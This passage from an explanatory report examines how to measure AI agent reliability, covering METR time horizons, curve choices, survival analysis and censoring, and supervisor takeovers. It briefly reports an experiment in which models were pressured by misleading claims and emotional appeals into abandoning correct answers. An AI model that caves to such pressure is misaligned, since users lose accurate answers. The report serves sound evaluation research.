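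Such a study would not need to be enormous to measure common failures. If the forecast failure rate is 3%, 1,000 carefully checked bookings should contain about 20 to 40 failures, and a count in that range would rule out a true rate of 6%. Checking the bookings would be the expensive part. Showing that the method works in general would require testing several agents, and studying rare disasters would require far more bookings.

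A search of research preprints found no study that reports both stress results for AI agents and the same agents' failure rates in ordinary use. Pan and colleagues similarly note that most recent agent studies use simulated tasks or faults that the researchers constructed, and that the findings need support from field observations before anyone uses them to estimate failure rates. The necessary records are missing, and companies often treat such data as proprietary.

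Some companies can observe their agents' ordinary failures but have no stress results to compare them with, and the study needs both. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 75% of the teams in the case studies evaluated their agents without a set of benchmark tasks. They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and comparisons between versions in live use. Most academic testers have stress results but no data on ordinary failures.

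*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies a live data analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users, using 574 past runs of its benchmark. A test of 200 questions, chosen to suit the agent's performance, came within about one percentage point of the full benchmark score on average. The shorter test can save money, but its agreement with the full benchmark does not show that either can predict what happens to users.

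Patel and colleagues propose judging a ranking of agents by how well it predicts rankings under new conditions. They suggest checking this with held-out tasks, different types of equipment, and requests that are reworded or otherwise altered, but they have not yet run the full study. All three checks compare one test with another, so they would be a step toward validation in ordinary use but would not provide it.

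Research on self-driving cars has come closer to measuring how far a stress test can be trusted. Hong and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Daniel Fremont and others that repeated simulated driving tests on a real track. The track result matched the simulation in 62.5% of the tests that were unsafe in simulation and 93.3% of those that were safe. The simulation clearly helped predict how the real car would behave. A test track still differs from a public road, but a similar comparison would provide the first such measurements for agents.

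A validation study should also compare the stress-test forecasts with a simpler forecast, the agent's failure rate on ordinary tasks without added stress. Stress testing takes more work and depends on more assumptions. If the unstressed rate predicts failures with customers just as well, the airline can use that rate and keep stress tests for finding faults to fix.

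## Do evaluations on long tasks already measure reliability?

The best-known tests of agents on long tasks come from METR, and they don't deliberately change the agent's surroundings, so they can't show how much change an agent tolerates. METR gives an agent software tasks of different lengths and estimates its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Success falls as tasks get longer, but the longer tasks also tend to be harder, so length alone may not explain the drop. This makes it difficult to treat the plotted results as a survival curve, as some analysts have, and read from it how much work an agent can get through before it fails. The suite also has too few tasks to show where an agent becomes 99% reliable.

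### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do the task as fast as they can. METR defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours, whereas an ordinary average would be two and a half. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks had no usable times, so METR relied on an expert's estimate for those.

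METR then runs the agent on each task, usually six or eight times, and scores every run as a pass or a fail. Finally, it fits a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and METR estimates h and β separately for each agent. When t equals h, the agent's chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

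The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours and a slope of 0.73. Its 80% horizon is 8 × (1/4)^(1/0.73), or about 1.2 hours. An employer who can accept at most one failure in five should therefore give this agent tasks much shorter than eight hours.

METR's tasks come in about 80 families of similar tasks. To stop large families from dominating the result, METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a family with only one task. To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeats the calculation on random resamples of the families, tasks and runs.

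Because one slope has to fit both easy and hard tasks, failures on easy tasks affect the estimate for hard ones. In a research note, METR changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The improved results lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, although the 80% horizon almost doubled. Without the failures on short tasks, a steeper curve fitted the data better, and it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

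This could mislead a tester who used time horizons to measure the effect of stress. If tool faults caused a few failures on easy tasks, they could flatten the curve and lengthen the 50% horizon, even though the agent had done worse.

### From one hour to a working week

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) introduced the time horizon measure and reported that the time experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. On the first suite, which had 170 tasks, the longest time horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

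By January 2026, the best models could do most of the tasks in METR's suite. METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31, so the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. The table shows how the horizon and its uncertainty grew.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
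| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR and describes the suite as nearly saturated. When an agent succeeds on almost every task, few tasks remain for estimating the task length at which its success rate falls to one half. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from about 12 hours to 7.2 when METR left out the 15% of tasks that are public. Most of that drop came from a few tasks that involve optimising machine learning code, which the model is especially good at. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

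The lengths of the tasks are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole analysis. The confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon but leaves the rate of growth unchanged.

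The doubling time is more sensitive to the choice of tasks. For models released since 2023, it was 165 days on the old suite and 131 on the new one. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, presents METR's latest results and adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about one working week, and that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original rate.

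The models did worse on work that requires judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. The week-long horizon therefore applies to work that a program can check, such as whether code runs, and not to work that someone has to judge, such as the quality of a research design.

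### Success curves as survival curves

Toby Ord originally suggested a constant hazard, meaning that each hour a task would take a human carries the same risk that the agent makes a fatal mistake. An agent that completes half of all eight-hour tasks should then complete a quarter of 16-hour tasks and an eighth of 24-hour tasks.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up this view because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. For an agent with a 50% horizon of h, such a curve has the form

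P(success) = 0.5^((t/h)^k),

where k is the shape, and a value of 1 means a constant hazard. A curve with an extra adjustable number nearly always fits better, so Ord would not have changed position over a better fit alone. The persuasive result was that k came out significantly below 1 for every model. The values clustered around 0.6. At that shape, the hazard falls by 24% each time the amount of work already done doubles.

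Newer models had a lower hazard at every point in a task, but the hazard declined over the task in nearly the same way. If that continues, the 99% horizon will double whenever the 50% horizon does. METR also expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trend at 50%, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. Neither argument gives the current length of the 99% horizon.

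For an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours, the answer depends almost entirely on which curve the analyst picks:

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Logistic, β = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 80% horizon | 2.6 hours | 1.2 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 90% horizon | 73 minutes | 21 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 7 minutes | 25 seconds | 53 seconds |
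| Success on an 80-hour task | 0.1% | 6% | 16% |

For the constant hazard, the 99% horizon is 8 hours × ln(0.99) / ln(0.5), or about seven minutes. For the Weibull curve, the same ratio of logarithms, 0.0145, is raised to the power 1/0.6 before multiplying by 8 hours, which gives about 25 seconds. A declining hazard puts more of the risk early in a task, so success is less likely on short tasks and more likely on very long ones than under a constant hazard with the same 50% horizon.

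The slope of 0.73 makes the Weibull and logistic curves in the table agree at 50% and 80%. Curves fitted freely to METR's data can differ more. Ord reports that the 99% horizon from the fitted Weibull curve is one-twentieth of the logistic figure.

METR's data don't show which curve is right. Ord notes that the logistic curve fits slightly better, but he leans toward the Weibull because it seemed more plausible before looking at the data, and he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". When METR left out one family of tasks at a time and used each curve to predict the agent's results on that family, the Weibull and the usual logistic curve did about equally well. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best, which suggests that there is too little data to estimate a separate slope for each model.

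The results for people are another reason to distrust the extreme ends of these curves. Hamilton estimated k for humans at 0.37. By the same calculation, a person with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have a 99% horizon of about 0.3 seconds, which is too short for any real task. Some of the people METR hired failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, which would flatten the human curve.

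Measuring the 99% horizon directly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, according to one of the original study's main authors, writing for METR. That many are needed because an agent with a true failure rate of 1% still has a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row. METR's January suite had 228 tasks across all lengths. The answer keys would also have to be nearly perfect. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every model would have an estimated 99% horizon of zero.

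An airline that wants 99% reliability learns very little from an agent's time horizon about whether the agent is that reliable, because the figure comes from tasks that the agent fails about half the time. The airline would never give an unsupervised agent such tasks.

### Longer tasks are different tasks

The survival reading has a deeper problem, which more data of the same kind would not solve. In a life test, an engineer follows the same component from the first hour to the thousandth. METR's curve compares an agent's results on a five-minute task with its results on a different, five-hour task. The longer task has more steps, but it may also require knowledge or skill that the shorter one doesn't.

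Copying 200 bookings from one system to another takes a clerk at the airline a whole day, but each booking is easy, so an agent's failures would mostly reflect exposure, meaning the number of chances to make a mistake. Working out the refund on a ticket that combines three airlines' rules may take an hour, but a clerk who doesn't know the rules can't do it at all, so an agent's failures there would mostly reflect difficulty. On a plot of success against human time, the copying job counts as harder because it takes longer.

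METR's breakdown of GPT-5's results shows how much the particular task matters. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a constant risk per hour caused the failures, nearly all the tasks would have mixed results. With six runs and a 50% chance of success each time, only about 3% of tasks would have the same result in all six.

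As in the earlier example of 100 booking tasks, such a mixture can make the average hazard fall even though the agent's risk on each task stays constant. Hamilton's estimates of k therefore describe how success changes across METR's collection of tasks and do not show whether an agent's risk falls during a run.

METR's logistic curve assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. They replaced the straight-line relationship with a smooth curve that could take any shape as long as it never fell. In their fuller version, two tasks with the same human time could also differ in difficulty, and tasks in the same family could share some of that difference.

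The flexible curve was nearly straight over most of the range but almost flat between two and 30 minutes, meaning that the models found a half-hour task hardly any harder than a two-minute one. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates also predicted held-out results better than METR's straight line did. They conclude that extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

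This flat stretch is hard to reconcile with a survival curve in human time. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of two-minute tasks. A 30-minute task is 15 times as long, so a constant hazard predicts a success rate of 0.9^15, or 21%. A Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 predicts 59%. If difficulty hardly changes between the two lengths, the agent should still succeed on nearly 90% of the 30-minute tasks. The flat stretch may come from the particular tasks METR chose in that range, but then the results depend on the choice of tasks rather than on a general risk per minute.

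The time a task takes a person is also a poor measure of the agent's own exposure to failure. METR emphasises that the time horizon does not measure how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish much faster than people do. Counting the agent's steps or tool calls would be better. METR's runs consist of many steps, so a researcher with access to the records could find the step at which each failed run first went wrong. That would show how the risk of failure changes within a run, although the researcher would have to decide which mistake caused the failure.

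### One run that keeps going

Testing whether agents get less reliable as they work requires following a single run for a long time. Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs introduced in 2025, does this by having an agent manage a simulated vending machine business over many simulated days. The agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee, and its score depends on how much money it makes. No single decision is difficult, but the agent has to keep making reasonable ones and remember which orders it has placed.

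METR deliberately excludes much of this work from its definition of a task. It counts solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up. A long task is one that can't easily be split up, such as repairing a complicated system in which every fix reveals another fault.

That rule is sensible for measuring ability, but the thousand repetitions matter a great deal for reliability. A booking agent that gets one request in 1,000 wrong will probably make a mistake within its first 1,000 requests, even if each is a five-minute task. A much longer time horizon may not make the agent any better at these short tasks.

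In a continuous run, mistakes can also accumulate. If the vending agent forgets that it has already ordered drinks, it may order them again, run short of cash and miss the next fee. A booking agent can carry a misunderstanding from one customer to the next if it keeps notes between them, but not if it starts afresh each time. METR's runs are independent of each other, so they only show mistakes that build up within one task.

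A final bank balance doesn't measure reliability either, because two agents could finish with the same balance even if only one kept the business running. One may earn a steady modest profit, while the other earns a large profit for 200 days and then stops ordering stock. To estimate a hazard, the tester would have to define a failure, such as missing a payment or leaving the machine empty for three days, and record when it first occurs in each run.

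Suppose 100 copies of an agent each run the business for 60 days. If ten fail in the first ten days and nine of the remaining 90 fail in the next ten, the hazard is steady at 10% per ten days. If only two of the 90 fail in the second period, the average hazard has fallen. But the agent may not be getting safer, because the copies with harder suppliers may have failed early, leaving mostly copies with easy ones.

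A tester can separate exposure from difficulty by giving the agent the same work at different points in a run. For the booking agent, the tester could put the same 20 requests at the start of some runs and after 200 other requests in others. If the agent fails on 2% of these requests early in a run and 6% late, the difference must come from what built up during the run, because the requests are the same. The cause could be a long conversation history or an error in the agent's notes, for example. To find out which, the tester could clear the history before the late requests and see whether the extra failures disappear.

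### What a tolerance test would vary

METR tries to give each agent good conditions. It uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold for each model, and adjusts the scaffold to remove failures unrelated to the model's ability. If the software that runs the tests breaks down, METR often has to restart the runs. This is right for a test of ability, because a server crash is unrelated to how well a model can program. But a business that uses the agent can't undo the effects of a server crash by restarting the run.

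The tasks also have clear instructions, need no knowledge of earlier conversations, and never require the agent to interact with a person over several turns. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. According to METR's note on the measure's limits, horizons were also 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that depend on seeing and using a computer screen than for software tasks. In the engineers' terms, a published time horizon has a narrow operating envelope, and a booking agent's work falls mostly outside it.

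METR once changed the agents' environment, although not to test their tolerance of such changes. In January 2026, it moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a system from the UK AI Security Institute. To check the effect of the move, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both systems.

| Model | Horizon in Vivaria | Horizon in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
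| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates in Vivaria, and METR suspects that Vivaria's prompts and scaffold suited them slightly better. The other differences could be due to chance. All of the new horizons were within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals mainly reflect uncertainty about which tasks to include, so they are too wide for comparing two runs of the same tasks. The comparison covers one unplanned change of unknown strength, so it can't provide a tolerance, but it shows that someone could test for tolerance with METR's tasks.

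Some evidence suggests that changing the conditions would matter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. Because METR has not measured all the models, Naam estimated their METR-style horizons from a general index of AI capability. For the same models, the estimated 80% horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available in September, Naam's estimate was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure. OpenAI's figure works out at about 12 minutes.

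The comparison is rough because the longer horizons are extrapolated from an index and the companies may not define success or task length as METR does. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection that Naam addresses. A 33-fold gap is still too large to ignore, but we can't tell from it how much comes from changing conditions, because real work also differs from METR's tasks in subject matter, instructions and how people judge the result.

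A tester could combine the two approaches by remeasuring the time horizon at each stress level. The figures below are invented. Agent A recovers from 95% of tool faults and agent B from 99%. Both make 60 tool calls for each hour of human work and, for simplicity, have a constant hazard.

| Share of tool calls failing | 50% horizon of A | 50% horizon of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 hours | 6 hours |
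| 2% | 4.7 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 10% | 1.8 hours | 3.9 hours |

Agent A has the longer horizon when every tool works, but B has the longer horizon when just 2% of calls fail. Small differences in recovery matter more on long tasks because an eight-hour task has 480 calls, about ten of which fail at that rate. An evaluation without faults would rank these agents in the wrong order for almost any business using them for long tasks.

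The main obstacle is the number of runs and the time they take. One evaluation already takes METR about 1,000 runs and at least a week or two, and every added stress level would need its own runs. A tester could do fewer runs by repeating only some of the tasks. For an airline, the most useful tasks to repeat would be the short ones that the agent almost always completes under normal conditions, since those are the tasks the airline would hand over.

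## What can be learned from runs in which the agent does not fail?

An agent that almost always completes its tasks gives a tester few failures to study, but runs without failures are informative too. If a booking agent works correctly for 100 steps and the tester then switches it off, its first failure would have come after step 100. Statisticians call such a run censored, because only a lower limit on its time to failure is known. Medical researchers and engineers have methods for using these lower limits, since many patients are still alive and many machines still working when a study ends. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) proposes using the same methods to predict how long AI agents will keep working, though its survival curves are hypothetical.

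### How a run can end without a failure

| Why the run ends | Example | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|
| Step limit | The tester stops every run at step 100 | No failure in 100 steps |
| Cost limit | The run uses up its token budget at step 70 | No failure in 70 steps, but the agent may have been stuck |
| Task finished | The booking is correct after 15 steps | No failure on this booking, and no more steps in which to fail |
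| Human takeover | A supervisor takes over at step 40 | No failure in 40 steps, but one may have been close |

A limit leads to censoring only if it belongs to the test. Missing a customer's real deadline is a failure.

### Ten runs and a survival curve

Suppose a tester runs a booking agent ten times on long jobs, with a cap of 100 steps. The agent fails in four runs, at steps 12, 30, 55 and 80. A human stops one run at step 40, and the other five reach the cap. What is the agent's chance of getting through 100 steps?

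The success rate is 50% if the stopped run counts as a failure and 60% if it counts as a success. Excluding the run gives five out of nine, or 56%, but ignores its 40 correct steps.

The usual solution is an estimate that Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier introduced in 1958. At each failure, the tester works out what share of the runs still going survived that step, then multiplies the shares together:

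S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all failure times up to t,

where dᵢ is the number of failures at a given step and nᵢ is the number of runs still going just before it.

| Step | Event | Runs still going | Share surviving | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Failure | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 30 | Failure | 9 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 40 | Human stops a run | 8 | All | 80% |
| 55 | Failure | 7 | 6/7 | 69% |
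| 80 | Failure | 6 | 5/6 | 57% |
| 100 | Five runs reach the cap | 5 | All | 57% |

The stopped run counts among the survivors at steps 12 and 30 and then leaves the calculation. This is equivalent to assuming that it would have done as well as the seven runs still going at step 40. Five of those seven reached the cap, so the stopped run counts as five-sevenths of a success, and the estimated success rate is (5 + 5/7)/10, or 57%.

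Ten runs are far too few for a precise answer. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026), a study of how long agents resist a reward, calculates its margins of error with Greenwood's formula. For these ten runs, the formula gives a 95% confidence interval from 25% to 89%. How the stopped run is counted changes the estimate by at most ten points, much less than chance could. With 1,000 runs and the same proportions, the interval would shrink to about three points either side of the estimate, and the method of counting stopped runs would matter more than chance.

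The curve also ends at step 100. The five runs that reached the cap might all have failed at step 101, so any forecast beyond the cap relies on an assumed shape, such as a Weibull curve.

### Tasks that finish early

A run in which the agent finishes the booking is harder to classify than one that is stopped before then. The agent can't fail at step 50 of a job that took 15 steps, so it is debatable whether its failure time is unobserved or doesn't exist.

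Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, take the second view. They measure how far an agent gets before its first invalid tool call, such as one that uses an out-of-date booking number. Their main curve shows the share of all runs that reach a given call with no invalid call so far. They don't treat runs that ended earlier as censored, because they know those runs never reached that call. They also report a second figure for only the runs with at least that many calls.

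The two figures can be very different. Suppose half of an airline's bookings take five calls and half take 20, and each call has a 1% chance of being invalid. At the tenth call, the main curve is at 45% because the short bookings have all ended. Of the bookings that reach a tenth call, 90% are still free of invalid calls. A tester who read the 45% as reliability would be counting completed bookings as failures.

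An airline that wants to know how many bookings go through cleanly needs the share of whole runs with no invalid call, rather than either figure. Rezaeian and colleagues also report this share, which is 88% in this example. The Kaplan-Meier estimate, with finished bookings treated as censored, is about 90% at the tenth call. It is the share of bookings that would get through ten calls without an invalid one if every booking took at least that many. The estimate is valid only if the short bookings would have gone as well as the long ones had they continued, and long bookings are often harder.

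Successful runs in these experiments also contained many mistakes. On one benchmark of multi-step tool use, an agent built on GPT-5.4 that followed an unchecked plan got the right final result in 94% of runs, but only 47% of its runs had no invalid calls. So at least 47% of all its runs succeeded despite an invalid call. When a second step checked the plan before the agent acted on it, 94% of runs had no invalid calls.

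A tester who counted only final failures would have seen 6% of runs go wrong and missed mistakes in about half of all runs. These near misses are worth recording because they are much more common than failures, so a test of a few hundred runs can measure them well. But counting them can't replace counting failures, because a tool that rejects an invalid call has usually prevented any harm, and a valid call that books the wrong flight would not be counted as a near miss.

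### What a pass or a fail leaves out

Most agent benchmarks report only whether each run succeeded. On a task of fixed length, a failed run shows that the agent went wrong before the end but not when, and a successful run shows only that any failure would have come at some later point.

Suppose two agents each fail in 40 of 100 runs of a 100-step job. The first makes the mistakes that cause its failures in the first ten steps, and the second makes them in the last ten. Both score 60% on the benchmark. An airline could use the first agent by having a person check its work at step ten, but the same check would miss the second agent's mistakes because they happen later.

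METR (2026) scores its attempts this way, with about 230 tasks and typically eight attempts at each. That is one reason its data can't settle how an agent's risk changes during a run. Hamilton (2026) fitted both a Weibull and a logistic curve to the results of 14 models, and each curve was the better fit for seven of them.

A log of the agent's actions can supply the missing step number, but someone has to decide which step counts as the failure. The booking agent might misread a date at step 12, book the wrong flight at step 55, and continue to step 100 before a program checks the database. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that gaps between an error and the failure are common. In 72% of the failed runs it examined, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

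For the survival curve, the tester could count the first wrong change to the airline's records as the failure, since that is when the customer is affected. If the tester checks the records only every 20 steps, a wrong booking at step 55 is found at step 60, and the tester knows only that it was made between steps 40 and 60. Versions of the Kaplan-Meier method handle this case too.

### People stop the runs that are going badly

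The Kaplan-Meier estimate assumes that a stopped run would have gone as well as those that continued. This is fair if the supervisor's shift ended at step 40. But supervisors usually step in because something looks wrong, so the stop is a sign that the run was likely to fail. Statisticians call this informative censoring.

Suppose a booking agent left alone would fail in 40 of 100 runs. A supervisor recognises that 20 of those 40 are going to fail and takes them over before any run has failed. Of the 80 runs that continue, 20 fail, so the Kaplan-Meier estimate of survival is 75%, although the agent would have survived only 60% of its runs if left alone. The estimate would be higher if the supervisor caught more of the runs headed for failure, and would reach 100% if the supervisor caught all 40.

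Removing interrupted runs can also make the agent look worse than it is, because some of those runs may have been going well. For example, some customers may interrupt as soon as the agent finds a good flight because they prefer to book it themselves.

Automatic limits can also remove struggling runs from the count early, as a watchful supervisor does. A limit of 100 steps affects every run equally if the tester counts exposure in steps. But a spending limit can end struggling runs sooner, because an agent that is stuck may write long passages of reasoning and use up its budget in fewer steps.

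The size of the error can't be determined from the results, because nobody observes what the agent would have done after a stop. The same records could come from an agent that was about to fail every time or from one that was about to recover.

#### Recording why each run stopped

The easiest remedy is to record the reason for every stop. The tester can then treat a run that ended with the supervisor's shift as ordinary censoring, and analyse stops caused by concern about the agent separately. The reason also matters for runs already marked as failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined the hand-crafted part of Who&When, a collection of failed agent runs. In 45% of the runs in that part, the model provider's content filter had crashed the run, and the surrounding software had then produced a final answer that no agent had written. Those failures reflect the filter rather than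 the agents' judgement.

Recorded reasons can also be ambiguous. A supervisor who writes "taking too long" may have been impatient, or may have noticed that the agent was repeating steps without making progress.

#### Bounds

A tester can also calculate the result twice, first assuming that every stopped run would have failed and then that every one would have succeeded. In the example with 100 runs, this gives a range from 60% to 80%, which includes the true 60%. This method requires no assumption about why people intervene. But the range is as wide as the share of stopped runs, so it spans 40 percentage points if supervisors stop 40% of runs, and sampling error widens it further. The method is most useful for agents that people rarely interrupt.

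#### Competing risks

Another approach treats a human takeover as a third outcome, alongside failure and success. Statisticians call this a competing-risk analysis, because whichever event comes first prevents the others. In the same example, 20% of runs fail, a human takes over 20%, and the agent completes 60%. These figures describe the agent and its supervisor together, so they are enough for an airline that plans to keep the supervisor.

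Supervised runs don't show what would happen if the airline removed the supervisor, which is what anyone measuring autonomy needs to know. The tester has to find out how the runs that the supervisor stopped would have ended. In a simulated airline, the tester can copy the state of the simulation at the moment of the stop and let the agent continue in the copy. If nine out of ten of these continued runs fail, about 18 of 20 stopped runs should count as failures. With real customers, letting a bad run continue would cause the harm that the supervisor was there to prevent.

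### Survival studies of language models

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models, mostly in simple settings where every run has the same limit. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and receive two. At each of up to 20 steps, an agent replied that it would either wait or eat the marshmallow, and choosing to eat ended the run.

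The team ran 84,540 trials with eight models. They varied whether the agent could see what others were doing, whether it had to question itself before answering, and what character it played, such as a child or someone who craves marshmallows. A run that lasted all 20 steps counted as censored.

About 82% of the agents waited until the end. Of all agents, 6.2% ate at the first step, and after that an average of about 0.7% of those remaining ate at each step. An ordinary success rate, 82% here, would not show this early peak.

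Part of the fall in risk comes from mixing different agents. At any given step, the odds of eating were 8.65 times as high for an agent playing a child as for one playing an adult, so the "children" left early and mostly "adults" remained. The models also differed greatly. Among the early endings that the team could classify, GPT-4o mini accounted for 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for 4,545. For Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, the risk rose a second time late in the run. A single curve for all eight models would therefore poorly predict when any one of them is likely to eat.

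Seeing other agents' choices had almost no effect on the risk, but requiring an agent to question itself raised the odds of eating by about 10%.

This experiment is good evidence that the timing of events can distinguish models, but weaker evidence about reliability. Eating the marshmallow was allowed, and an impatient "child" may be playing its part well. Bogdanov and colleagues say that the setting does not represent real deployment, and the models, which include Claude 3 Haiku, are well behind the best available ones. The study also avoided the hardest statistical problem, because almost no runs ended early for reasons other than eating. The Kaplan-Meier curve is therefore the same as a simple count of agents still waiting.

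In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) used an event closer to a real failure, the first wrong answer after a correct one. They asked nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 700 questions and kept the conversations in which the first answer was correct. They then sent up to eight follow-up messages to try to talk the model out of that answer, for example with misleading claims, emotional appeals or the supposed opinion of an expert. A conversation with eight correct replies counted as censored.

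In 88 of the 140 held-out conversations, the model eventually gave a wrong answer, on average between the fifth and sixth follow-up. Failure was more likely when a message differed sharply in meaning from the one before it. For GPT-4o, an accelerated failure time model estimated that such a shift cut the time to the first wrong answer to about 15% of its usual length, an acceleration factor of almost seven. A tolerance test needs this kind of number. But the experiment did not vary the size of the shift separately from the content of the message. An appeal to authority may be both a sharp change of subject and a persuasive argument, and the failure time model can't fully separate the two effects.

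Li and colleagues also used their model to raise an alarm when failure within the next two turns seemed likely. The alarm preceded 76% of the failures, typically by two turns, and went off falsely in 19% of the conversations that did not fail. A simpler alarm based only on changes in meaning caught 62% of the failures and had a false alarm rate of 32%. An airline could use such a monitor to decide when a person should look at a conversation, although nobody has yet tested this one live.

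The paper's results on total change over a conversation need caution because they seem to conflict. It reports that a large total protects the model, but also that the quarter of conversations with the most total change failed soonest, after a median of 4.2 turns compared with nearly eight for the low-risk group. Longer conversations also have more time to build up change, so survival may explain the high total rather than result from it.

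The paper also concludes that accelerated failure time models predict with about half the error of the main alternative. Part of this advantage comes from the last turns, where one of the models has an error of 0.000 at turn eight. An error that low would require predicting almost perfectly which conversations would survive, and the model's other results rule that out. It probably results from how the team scored censored conversations. The ranking of the models may still be right, but the size of the gap is doubtful.

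### People who gave up

Censoring also affects how evaluators measure people. METR sets a task's length from the times of people who succeeded and ignores the times of those who failed. But someone who works properly for six hours without finishing has shown that the task would take them more than six hours.

Suppose one person finishes a task in one hour, another finishes in four, and a third gives up after six. METR's method takes the geometric mean of only the first two times, which gives a length of two hours. If the third person had finished at six hours, the geometric mean of all three times would be 2.9 hours. The true figure must be higher, because that person still had work to do.

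METR (2026), a January note by one of the original METR study's main authors, acknowledges that treating failures this way would make the tasks look longer. Failures were left out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. This concern is reasonable, since someone who misread the instructions and submitted a wrong answer after 20 minutes provides almost no information about how long the right answer takes.

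In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of November 2026, counting the failed attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28 to 47%. An eight-hour horizon would become roughly 10 to 12 hours, although the model's results on the tasks had not changed.

The reanalysis does not rule out bias from how METR assigned tasks to people. If the most skilled people got the hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional. This could also distort the trend, because newer models' horizons depend more on the hard tasks. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

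### What zero failures prove

Sometimes every run is censored because the agent never fails. That is good news, but it doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If an agent fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, its chance of passing n runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the tester needs enough runs to bring this chance down to 5%:

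n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p.

| Reliability to be shown | Runs needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

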